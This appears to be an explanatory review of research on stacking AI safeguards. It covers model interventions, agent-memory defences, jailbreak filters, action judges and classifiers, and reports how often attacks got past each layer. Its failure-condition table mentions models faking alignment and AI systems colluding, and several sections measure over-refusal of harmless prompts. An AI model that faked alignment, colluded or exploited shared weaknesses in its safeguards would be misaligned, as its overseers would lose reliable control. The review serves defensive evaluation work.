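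Each defence worked as designed in the researchers' test on pictures of clothing. The watermarked model gave the preset answer 99.9% of the time. After further training meant to remove hidden patterns, it did so 10.2% of the time, about as often as a model that never had a watermark.

The other cause is that a later change overwrites an earlier one. Duddu and colleagues trained a classifier to resist images that an attacker has subtly altered, and then pruned it, deleting some parameters to remove hidden patterns. Accuracy on altered images fell from 76.6% with the first defence alone to 46.0% with both. On a second dataset, of faces, it fell from 37.4% to zero. The researchers suspect that the parameters deleted to remove hidden patterns also helped the classifier resist altered images.

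They tested 30 previously untried pairs of defences, and eight conflicted on at least one of the two sets of images. Adjusting the settings resolved only one of the eight conflicts. They also proposed a short series of questions for predicting conflicts without an experiment, such as whether the first defence relies on something that the second removes. The predictions were right for 27 of the 30 pairs, but the other three were conflicts predicted to be safe. The questions are therefore useful for ruling pairs out, but a pair that passes still needs to be tested.

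Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, studied language models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters. They combined three kinds of change in 417 ways:

- editing, which corrects particular facts
- unlearning, which removes knowledge such as how to build weapons
- compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by deleting parameters or storing them less precisely

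Compression often weakened the other two interventions. Developers compress most models before releasing them, so this routine engineering step, which isn't a safety measure, can undo part of a control that worked in testing.

The order of the changes mattered too. Pruning generally damaged edits less when done first, and unlearning usually worked better before compression. That would suggest unlearning first, then pruning, then editing, but the best order varied with the method. With one method of storing parameters less precisely, switching the order changed the model's score on questions about hazardous biology and hacking by 18 percentage points. With another, the difference was one point. Editing and unlearning worked well together when the unlearning method was good.

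A general knowledge test would have missed much of this. For one combination of editing and pruning, the order in which they were applied changed the success of the edits by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely changed the score on a standard exam for language models. A developer who tests only a model's general ability after an update will not find out whether it is still safe.

These experiments are old by the standards of the field, and compression is not a defence. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in which both changes were meant to protect people. The researchers used six open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and two methods for each of three aims: refusing harmful requests, forgetting private data and reducing stereotypes. On each model, they applied one method and then a second with a different aim, which gave 144 ordered pairs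 in all. In 57 of them, the second method achieved its own aim but undid some of the first method's improvement.

That count includes some tiny losses. By the paper's figures, the second method reversed more than a tenth of the first method's gain in 31 pairs. The largest reversal was 80%, so the first risk never returned to its original level. In 81 pairs, the first risk fell further after the second method, though sometimes only slightly. Conflicts were common in this experiment, but a second defence was more likely to help the first than to hurt it.

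Most of the results depended on the model. On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, applying one unlearning method after safety training reversed 70% of the safety gain. On a larger Gemma model, the same sequence cut harmful answers further, from 27% of test prompts to 14%. The order of the interventions also mattered. On the smallest Llama model, another unlearning method reversed 31% of the safety gain when it came after safety training, but when it came first, the later safety training did not weaken the unlearning.

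Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these conflicts might disappear if the training were repeated. But chance is unlikely to explain the results for adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even when someone has distorted its input. In all 12 cases where it was applied second, it reversed between 19% and 72% of the earlier progress on stereotypes. Harmful answers fell each time, so a developer who measured only those would have missed the setback.

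The researchers also examined the models' internal activity in 11 cases. In the eight where the first defence weakened, the second had shifted that activity in the opposite direction to the first. In the three where it did not weaken, both had shifted it the same way. The researchers then repeated six of the conflicting sequences with a penalty for opposing the first shift. The first defence no longer weakened, and the second kept at least about 97% of its effect. Six selected cases are a small sample, but they suggest that developers can often avoid this kind of interference once they have measured it.

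### Four defences for an AI agent's memory

Many defences screen a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four that protect the long-term memory of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. An attacker may plant a false statement in a conversation, hoping the agent will store it and later treat it as fact.

Three of the defences screen each turn of a conversation before the agent stores anything. Sanitisation looks for suspicious phrases, provenance checking blocks text that did not come from the user, and anomaly detection uses a language model to check whether the turn looks suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, uses a model to check whether each memory should be trusted when the agent retrieves it. Bhowmik ran the defences separately and together on five long conversations, with 255 questions per run and three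 runs of each arrangement. The runs included no attacks because the aim was to measure the defences' drawbacks in ordinary use.

| Defence | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra text processed | Blocked or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | Nothing |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | 0% | Nothing |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
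| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

No defence detectably reduced the agent's accuracy, either alone or in the full set. The intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points on each side, so the study could have missed a loss of a point or two. An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the reranker. Bhowmik later found that the runs with the reranker had used a different language model from the runs without a defence, which accounted for 2.9 of those points.

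The gain of 4.7 points is probably not real either. When anomaly detection blocks one turn, the agent forms different memories from the turns that follow, and its answers change for reasons unrelated to safety. In one conversation, sanitisation and provenance checking shifted accuracy by 6 and 9 points without blocking anything.

Most of the reranker's mistakes also did not show up in the accuracy figures. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 dropped memories found that only two of the decisions were justified. Of the other 48 memories, 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. Such mistakes might do more harm in a job where each memory matters more.

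The most direct case of interference was a programming error. Bhowmik combined the defences by wrapping each one around the next, but the reranker was written to access the memory store directly. The wrapping blocked that access, so the reranker failed on every question. Bhowmik noticed the error because the program crashed, and fixed it before the runs in the table.

In the earlier version of the code, a model check that kept failing counted as a verdict of "harmless" or "trustworthy". If the reranker had handled its lost connection the same way, it would have approved every memory. The developer would then have believed the package had four working defences when it had three. Because the test included no attacks, the accuracy figures would have looked excellent, and the failure could easily have been mistaken for a real result.

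### How components do harm together

A harmful component does harm whether or not the others are present, but a bundle can hide it, as the ventilator bundle may have done with chlorhexidine. Developers can find such a component by testing each one alone, on every outcome that matters, and by testing the finished package with each one removed. A harmful component is also the simplest explanation for Anthony's result, though nobody has shown which of the five practices was responsible.

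Testing components one at a time cannot reveal problems that arise when one component changes what the next one works on. There is good evidence that this happens in AI systems, both in retrained models and in Bhowmik's wrapping error. It can also happen when every component is working. In one of Bhowmik's conversations, anomaly detection blocked a single turn, and only 31% of the agent's later answers matched the originals word for word. The change did no visible damage there, but the reranker in the full set was ranking different memories than it had when tested alone. The evidence for hospital bundles is much weaker. The surgical trial is compatible with a harmful interaction but doesn't demonstrate one.

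Each added control can increase the burden even if the controls don't affect each other. The amount of text that Bhowmik's combined defences processed was almost exactly the sum of what each processed alone, which is a modest burden. False alarms can be a much larger one. Bhowmik cites an earlier test in which a single detector cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 69.0% to 41.5%. In hospitals the burden falls on staff, which may be why hand hygiene improved less in the PROHIBIT hospitals that ran two programmes at once than in those that ran only the hand hygiene programme.

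People may also take less care because they trust the other layers. An engineer might approve an agent's action because a filter has already let it through. This is plausible and would worry anyone who relies on human review as the last layer, but none of the studies described here, in hospitals or in AI companies, measured it. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by asking two groups of reviewers to approve or reject the same actions and telling only one group that an automatic filter had checked them first.

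## Whether layered safeguards on language models fail together

Safeguards can all miss the same harmful request even if they never interfere with one another. Defence in depth works only if this is rare, which developers often expect because the safeguards work in different ways.

### Ten layers and one in ten billion

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If harm occurs only when all ten fail at once, and their failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

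Real layers fall between these extremes. Two layers have correlated failures when they miss the same cases more often than they would by chance. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be the better one to add if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of harmful cases. If a second layer also misses 10%, and the correlation φ between their misses is 0.5, then 5.5% of harmful cases get past both. If the second layer instead misses 30%, but independently of the first, only 3% do.

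Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same multiplication to AI safeguards, using invented detection rates. If a model refuses 60% of one kind of attack, a classifier on its inputs catches 70% and a filter on its outputs catches 50%, then 6% of those attacks get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). They also list ways the calculation can fail. An input that fools a model may also fool the model judging it if both come from the same family. Two filters that can't read Telugu written in Latin letters will both miss a harmful request written that way, however well they do in English.

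### Failure conditions that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend, and asked which of seven conditions might make each one fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In learning from AI feedback, another model does the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

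The table compares these three with two less similar techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Condition that might defeat the technique | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
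| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model pretends to be aligned from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training sets off broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
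| The model generalises dangerously from its alignment training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions, so a developer who used all three would have less protection than the number of layers suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalisation. When Dung and Mai summarise this pair, they describe representation engineering as prone only to pretended alignment, but their table also marks it as prone to dangerous generalisation.

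These entries are the judgement of two researchers, who call the analysis exploratory. "Yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques with the same entries could still fail on different occasions. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is. It can help identify layers that might fail together, but it can't replace measuring whether they do.

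### Independently written programs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption decades ago. Some safety systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two US universities each write a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases.

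Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task, for example, was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The shared faults the researchers analysed all involved students from both universities, so shared teachers don't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that people tend to make mistakes in those parts even when they work separately.

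A second program still helped a great deal. By the paper's counts, individual programs failed on an average of about 700 tests in a million, while pairs failed together on an average of about 13. If failures had been independent, the expected figure for pairs would have been less than one. Knight and Leveson warned that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

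### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers have a similar problem with machinery. A plant may install two pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood or a maintenance error can disable both. They call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta factor, β, the share of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables all the redundant parts at once. If each of n parts fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is

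βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Adding parts shrinks only the second term, the chance that they all fail independently. In the ten-layer example, suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a common cause. Two layers would then fail together 1.4% of the time, three layers 0.6% and ten layers 0.5%. That last figure is one in 200, compared with one in ten billion if the layers failed independently. Almost all the benefit comes from the first three layers, and only removing the common cause would reduce the rate much further.

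Nuclear engineers now mostly use more detailed models with separate figures for two parts failing together, three parts, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how US researchers estimate these figures from recorded failures and update them every five years. In about 1.1% of the recorded cases where a motor-driven pump failed to start, a common cause stopped exactly two pumps. For failures caused by the environment, the figure was 3.5%. The estimates are getting harder to make because plants now record only about three common-cause events a year, down from 33 around 2000.

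A β for AI safeguards would be less dependable. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that such engineering models assume the demands on a system follow a fixed pattern, even if an unknown one. Attackers break this assumption because they choose their requests and can look for weaknesses the safeguards share.

### Seven safeguards around an older model

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, security researchers commonly recommended stacking safeguards but had not measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests. Most of their results come from Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak built-in protection. They chose it because studying how safeguards fail together requires some failures.

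Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack that reworked each request to suit the safeguard it faced. They ran the attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and an AI grader classified the answers as harmful or not. They also gave the system 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
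|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model alone | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly check | Blocks unusual strings of characters | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's activity at an early stage of processing | 75% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads the same activity about halfway through | 73% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
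| Vote | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard | A separate classifier that screens requests and answers | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard reduced attack success by a large amount. The vote reduced it a little, and with each of the other five safeguards, the success rate was within the margin of error of the rate with no safeguard. The 75% attack success rate with the priming prompt doesn't mean that the prompt helped attackers, because the attacks on safeguards started from prompts that had already worked on the unguarded model.

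To find out whether safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- whether an attacker can obtain the same kinds of harm past each safeguard, when free to write a new prompt for each
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt
- how much gets past the whole set when the attacker faces all of it at once

An attacker might get instructions for the same crime past two safeguards separately, using prompts that the other safeguard would have caught. The pair would then look weak on the first measure and strong on the second. Neither measure determines the third, because a prompt that gets past all the safeguards together may be much harder to find, and some safeguards change what later ones receive.

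### Easy requests and shared weakness

On the first measure, the safeguards seemed to share weaknesses. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so the attacks mostly succeeded on the same requests whichever safeguard they faced.

As a control for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguard and compared the runs with one another. The average φ between runs was 0.62, so two runs with no safeguard agreed about as well as two runs against different safeguards. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded 0.62, but by no more than 0.03. The three estimates averaged to get 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and the interval for a pair was typically 0.34 wide.

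Differences in difficulty between requests can produce this kind of agreement. Suppose that, of 100 harmful requests, 50 are easy to get past safeguards and 50 are hard. Two safeguards each miss 90% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones, and within each group their misses are unrelated. Each safeguard then misses 50 requests. Both safeguards miss the same 41 requests (81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones), whereas independence would predict 25. This gives a φ of 0.64, even though the safeguards have no flaw in common.

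Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty explained most of the agreement between safeguards. When they accounted for how often each request had succeeded against the unguarded model, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.59 to 0.17. They also fitted a statistical model in which the safeguards shared only difficulty, and it predicted a φ of 0.49, or 83% of the observed value. This resembles Knight and Leveson's explanation of their programs' shared failures, that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

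In the invented example, 41 requests get past both safeguards whatever the reason, but the reason matters when choosing a third safeguard. If the first two failed because they used the same method, a safeguard with a different method would be a good choice. If they failed because some requests are easy to get answered, a different method helps only if it works on those requests.

The remaining φ of 0.17 could reflect a real shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected one because all seven safeguards surround the same model, but their experiment could not separate it from other causes, such as the grading or how the test requests were written. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which tested checks on the actions of AI agents, could not separate shared weakness from difficulty either.

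The guard's pairs had much lower correlations, from 0.01 to 0.11, but when one safeguard is much stronger than the other, φ can be low even if the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses. The guard let through only nine of 300 attempts. When one safeguard misses 3% of requests and another misses 72%, φ cannot be higher than about 0.11. The guard and the likelihood filter reached that maximum, which means that every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

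### Failing on the same prompt

For the second measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts that the attack produced in one run and gave each prompt to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe failed on exactly the same prompts, which gives a φ of 1, the highest possible value. The failures matched because neither safeguard blocked any of the prompts, so both passed on the model's own answer every time.

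The guard blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, while the middle probe blocked 30 and the anomaly check blocked seven. Four of the seven safeguards blocked almost none of this attack's prompts, so correlations among those four are weak evidence of whether their methods miss the same kinds of attack. Stricter settings might have made them block more, but they would also have refused more harmless requests.

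Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed this only because they had also given the 800 prompts to the unguarded model, and they recommend that others do the same. The comparison was useful again on their second model, Llama-2-7B, which is also from 2023 but refuses far more readily. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts there, but almost none of those would have worked on the unguarded model.

### What got past the assembled set

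For the third measure, which matters most to a developer, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven safeguards together, then the six without the guard, then four pairs. They compared each result with that of the best single safeguard in the combination and with a prediction based on the separate tests. Under that prediction, a request gets through only if the attack had beaten every safeguard in the combination separately on that request.

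| Safeguards used together | Attacks that succeeded | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard | 57% | 65% | 47% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 72% | 72% | 65% |
| Both probes | 75% | 73% | 67% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| Anomaly check and vote | 66% | 65% | 59% |

With all seven safeguards in place, the attack succeeded 7 times in 300, compared with 9 times against the guard alone. That difference could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the other six safeguards added anything.

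The six weaker safeguards together did somewhat better than the best of them, the vote, did alone. This is the study's clearest sign that a set of safeguards can beat its best member, but the intervals overlap (51% to 62% for the six, 59% to 70% for the vote). On Llama-2 the six showed no such advantage, with 6.3% of attacks succeeding against the full set and 5.3% against its best member.

None of the four pairs beat its stronger member. Three appear to do slightly worse, but the differences of one to three points are well within chance. The attack also generated new prompts for each pair. If the prompts had been a fixed list and the safeguards only admitted or blocked them, no pair could have done worse than its stronger member.

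Multiplying the miss rates of the six weaker safeguards would give a combined miss rate of about 14%, a quarter of the true figure. The prediction in the table was closer because it accounted for which requests had succeeded, but it was still ten percentage points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that testing safeguards separately gives a best-case estimate, and they attribute the gap to safeguards affecting one another when combined.

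Chance variation between attack runs may explain much of that gap. Each run against the unguarded model succeeded on about 74% of requests, but not always the same ones. With a φ of 0.62, any two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. The method would therefore predict that two useless safeguards cut attack success from 74% to 67%, which is very close to its prediction for three of the four pairs. With six safeguards, at least one run is more likely to fail by chance, so the prediction would be lower still. Whatever the cause of the gap, a developer who relied on the prediction would have overestimated how well the package worked.

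### The cost in false refusals

The seven safeguards together refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, 23 more than the 60 expected from the separate tests. No safeguard refused any of those 23 by itself.

If the safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently of one another, the total would have been 81. The estimate is lower, at 60, because many of the safeguards refused the same prompts, but the assembled set produced enough additional refusals to bring the actual total above 81.

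The guard alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards lowered successful attacks to 2%, a difference that may be noise, and more than tripled false refusals. The six without the guard did much worse than the guard alone, letting through 57% of attacks and refusing 82% of harmless prompts.

The result was even more lopsided on a separate set of 400 harmless prompts meant to provoke false refusals. The full set of safeguards refused 99.5% of them, compared with 35% for the guard and 16% for the unguarded model. A company could not sell a product that refused this often, though ordinary users' requests would look less suspicious than these prompts.

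### A different kind of attack

The case for using the guard alone depends on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests of single safeguards with another automated attack, which typically made 24 tries per request instead of 720. This attack succeeded 22% of the time against the unguarded model, far less often than the main attack. Against the guard, it succeeded 19% of the time (interval 15% to 24%), six times as often as the main attack.

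The guard made very little difference in this test. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that it is still useful because about 81% of these attempts failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The number of tries does not easily explain the result either, since the attack that did better against the guard made one-thirtieth as many.

The priming prompt showed the opposite pattern to the guard. It was useless against the main attack but cut the success rate of the other attack from 22% to 7%, the lowest rate for any safeguard. Anyone who had tested only the main attack would have kept the guard and removed the priming prompt. The likelihood filter was also inconsistent, blocking every prompt in an older, fixed attack but none in the main one.

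This is the study's best argument for layering safeguards. Against each attack, one safeguard provided most of the protection and the others looked redundant. If the guard and the priming prompt each stay as effective when combined, using both would stop an attacker who can choose between the two attacks more often than using either alone. This is a guess, because Alotaibi and Ahmed did not include that pair among the four combinations they tested, and their results for combinations come from the main attack. The priming prompt also had the highest rate of false refusals.

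The conclusion about correlations held up better. With the other attack, φ between unguarded runs averaged 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded that average, by 0.03. Difficulty explained 48% of the agreement under this attack and 34% on Llama-2, compared with 71% in the main test, so 71% is not a general figure for AI safeguards.

### Uncertain grades and rare failures

Some of the smaller differences in the study may come from grading. When the AI grader judged the same answer twice, it changed its verdict on whether the answer was harmful 4.7% of the time. A second grader agreed with it on 78% to 87% of the answers in three samples. One researcher read 618 answers without seeing the grades and called 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the graders. Most of these answers were chosen because they were hard to judge.

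Using the researcher's verdicts raised attack success by up to six points, depending on the safeguard, and no pair that excluded the guard was above the control. The main finding about correlations therefore does not depend on who did the grading. Errors of this size could not explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could matter for the difference between 65% and 57%, which is the evidence that the six weaker safeguards together improved on the best of them.

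Both models were small and more than three years old by late 2026, and each attack was a single prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the same pattern holds for the largest commercial models. Combining safeguards might help more when several of them are strong. In this set, one was strong and four did almost nothing against the main attack.

It would also be harder to show. On Llama-2, the main attack succeeded against the unguarded model only 15% of the time, and the estimates of φ between unguarded runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide to serve as a control. All seven safeguards together stopped every one of 300 attempts, but they also refused every harmless prompt. Better safeguards leave even fewer failures to compare. In the earlier example of two strong safeguards, about one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both, so a developer who made 10,000 attempts could expect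 only one joint failure.

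## Where different kinds of AI control add to one another

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one model, and six of them added almost nothing to the strongest one's protection against the main attack they tested. A package may do better if its components use different information. For example, a fixed list of forbidden patterns and a language model that judges meaning are less likely to make the same mistakes.

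### Fixed rules and language-model judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang tested this idea on actions proposed by AI agents, which a company can check before they take effect. Yang applied several checks to 1,119 test actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the text of an action for known patterns. The others were language models that read the same text and rated its risks. Each check could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or refer it to a person.

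| Checks | Dangerous actions each missed alone | Missed by both | Predicted if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

Each pair did better than its better member alone. Adding a second judge to the first halved the misses, which may well be worth paying for, but adding the rules instead cut them by nearly 90%. Neither pair showed synergy. The rules and the judge together missed about as many actions as expected if their misses were independent, while the two judges missed almost five times as many as expected.

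As in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the difficulty of individual cases explained part of the overlap in the judges' misses. It accounted for 32% to 62% of the joint misses beyond those expected by chance, depending on how Yang measured it.

### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts these results into a count of equivalent layers. The count is the number of independent checks that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each missed as often as the package's members typically do:

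equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates)

The geometric mean of the rules' and the judge's miss rates is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, and their joint miss rate is 7 in 560, or 0.0125. Together they are therefore equivalent to ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.1 independent checks. The two judges together are equivalent to ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third as much as an independent check would.

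The count can be misleading when one check is much better than the other. Suppose one misses 1% of dangerous actions, the other misses 50%, and everything that gets past the better check also gets past the weaker one. The weaker check then adds nothing, but the count is still ln(0.01) / ln(0.071) ≈ 1.7. Yang therefore gives the lowest possible count for each pair, which is close to 1 for both pairs in the table.

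A high count also doesn't mean a package is good. Two independent checks that each miss half of all dangerous actions have a count of 2 but together let 25% through, while the two judges have a count of only 1.3 and let 5% through.

Pairing a judge with rules consistently scored higher than pairing it with another judge. The rules scored between 1.8 and 2.1 with each of four judges, while pairs of those judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6. A further judge from another company, DeepSeek, scored 1.3 to 1.4 with each of the four, so adding a second judge from a different company did not substitute for adding a different kind of check.

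The pattern of overlap barely changed when Yang repeated the test, but the miss rates of individual judges were much less stable. One judge missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions in the main run and only 21 in the repeat, which used an older version of the same model. The pattern of overlap may therefore be a better guide to choosing components than any single accuracy score.

These results do not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Yang detected no correlation between their misses, but a test planned to show independence failed, mainly because too few misses were joint. On 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. For pairs of rules and judges, the misses on this code were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

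Nobody adapted the test actions to get past the checks, either. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

### What a component adds to the others

In Yang's data, picking the most accurate check would have been a poor way to choose which one to add. If referring an action to a person counts as a miss, the rules missed 13.9% of dangerous actions and the four judges missed 13.3% on average. But when Yang started with three judges, adding the fourth caught between 0 and 13 of the actions the three had missed, depending on which judge came last. Adding the rules instead caught between 17 and 28.

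Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Almost all of the new catches were actions that every judge already blocked. A crude list of 50 patterns added more to the judges, even though it missed 86% of dangerous actions. It caught two or three that each group of judges had let through, although so few catches might not justify running the list.

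Even a fully independent check helps little if it is weak. The rule set missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions of a kind it was not written to catch, so at best it would stop about half of those a judge missed. It missed only about 6% of the other dangerous actions, but developers had tuned the rules on some of those and added new rules after seeing others. A company that faces new kinds of dangerous action should not expect a joint miss rate of 1.3%.

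A judge's value also depended on how Yang counted referrals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was the most accurate judge if a referral counts as stopping the action, but it missed 9.8% and its accuracy was unremarkable if not. Counting referrals as stops changed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that referred most often.

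The rates in the table count referrals as stops, but a referral stops an action only if a person reviews it and makes the right decision, and the study had no human reviewers. When referrals don't count as stops, the two judges together missed 6.3%, while the rules and the judge still missed 1.3%.

### Defences against different threats

Components can also complement each other by dealing with different threats. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) attacked four mock chatbots with an automated scanner and counted the responses that showed a weakness, called findings. The first chatbot had no defences. The second had only a refusal filter, which rejects requests containing known attack phrases. The third had only budget controls, which limit the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. The fourth had both, and it also required a login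 to see its tools and removed passwords and personal data from its text.

| Threat | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the chatbot's hidden instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
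| Excessive use of computing resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The defence levels with totals of 40, 25, 6 and 0 are not cumulative. The chatbot with budget controls had no refusal filter, so the fall from 25 to 6 does not measure the effect of adding budget controls to a filter.

The filter alone removed 15 of the original 40 findings, and the budget controls alone removed 34, including all 15 that the filter removed. By these counts, the filter was redundant and the login requirement removed the last six findings. The full package outperformed the budget controls, its best tested part, leaving no findings compared with six.

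However, the budget controls got credit for blocking jailbreaks, which they were not designed to do. The scanner sent many requests in quick succession from one address, and the limit of five per second blocked the excess regardless of content. A jailbreak that arrived just after a burst of other requests therefore failed, although it would have worked a few seconds later.

Maiorano then sent 60 attack prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, along with five rewordings of each. The budget controls blocked none of them. The filter blocked 10% of the originals and 2% of the rewordings, and the full package blocked the same shares. For jailbreaks, rewording cut the filter's block rate from 20% to 5%. For attempts to extract hidden instructions, the rate fell from 25% to zero, though that 25% was only two prompts out of eight.

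The package therefore beat its best part in one test and only equalled it in the other. The remaining defences may still be useful, since the slower test included no attempt to open the list of tools. But that test shows that a total across many threats can hide a package's weakness against one of them.

Maiorano also placed a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences, and the block rates did not change. Maiorano concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable in this test. But the test counted only a fixed refusal message or an error code as a block, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. Maiorano notes that researchers would need a full factorial experiment to find out whether the defences strengthen or weaken one another.

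### Classifiers for requests and answers

Anthropic added its safeguards one at a time, so here each level includes the earlier ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The researchers paid people to attack the guarded model and later replayed a sample of the attacks with fewer safeguards.

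| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave sufficiently harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts. The researchers think this is because attackers had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers.

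The answer classifier removed three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two safeguards. These figures don't show whether the classifiers fail independently, because the comparison has no result for the answer classifier without the request classifier. If their misses were independent, the answer classifier with safety training alone would let through about 3.5% of attacks, a quarter of 14%. If it let through only 1%, the two classifiers would be catching many of the same attacks, and the request classifier would be adding much less than the table suggests. The package clearly beats safety training and the request classifier, but its margin over its best component is unknown.

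Sharma and colleagues designed the classifiers to compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, the answer classifier may not recognise a harmful answer written in code, so they trained the request classifier to block requests for such answers.

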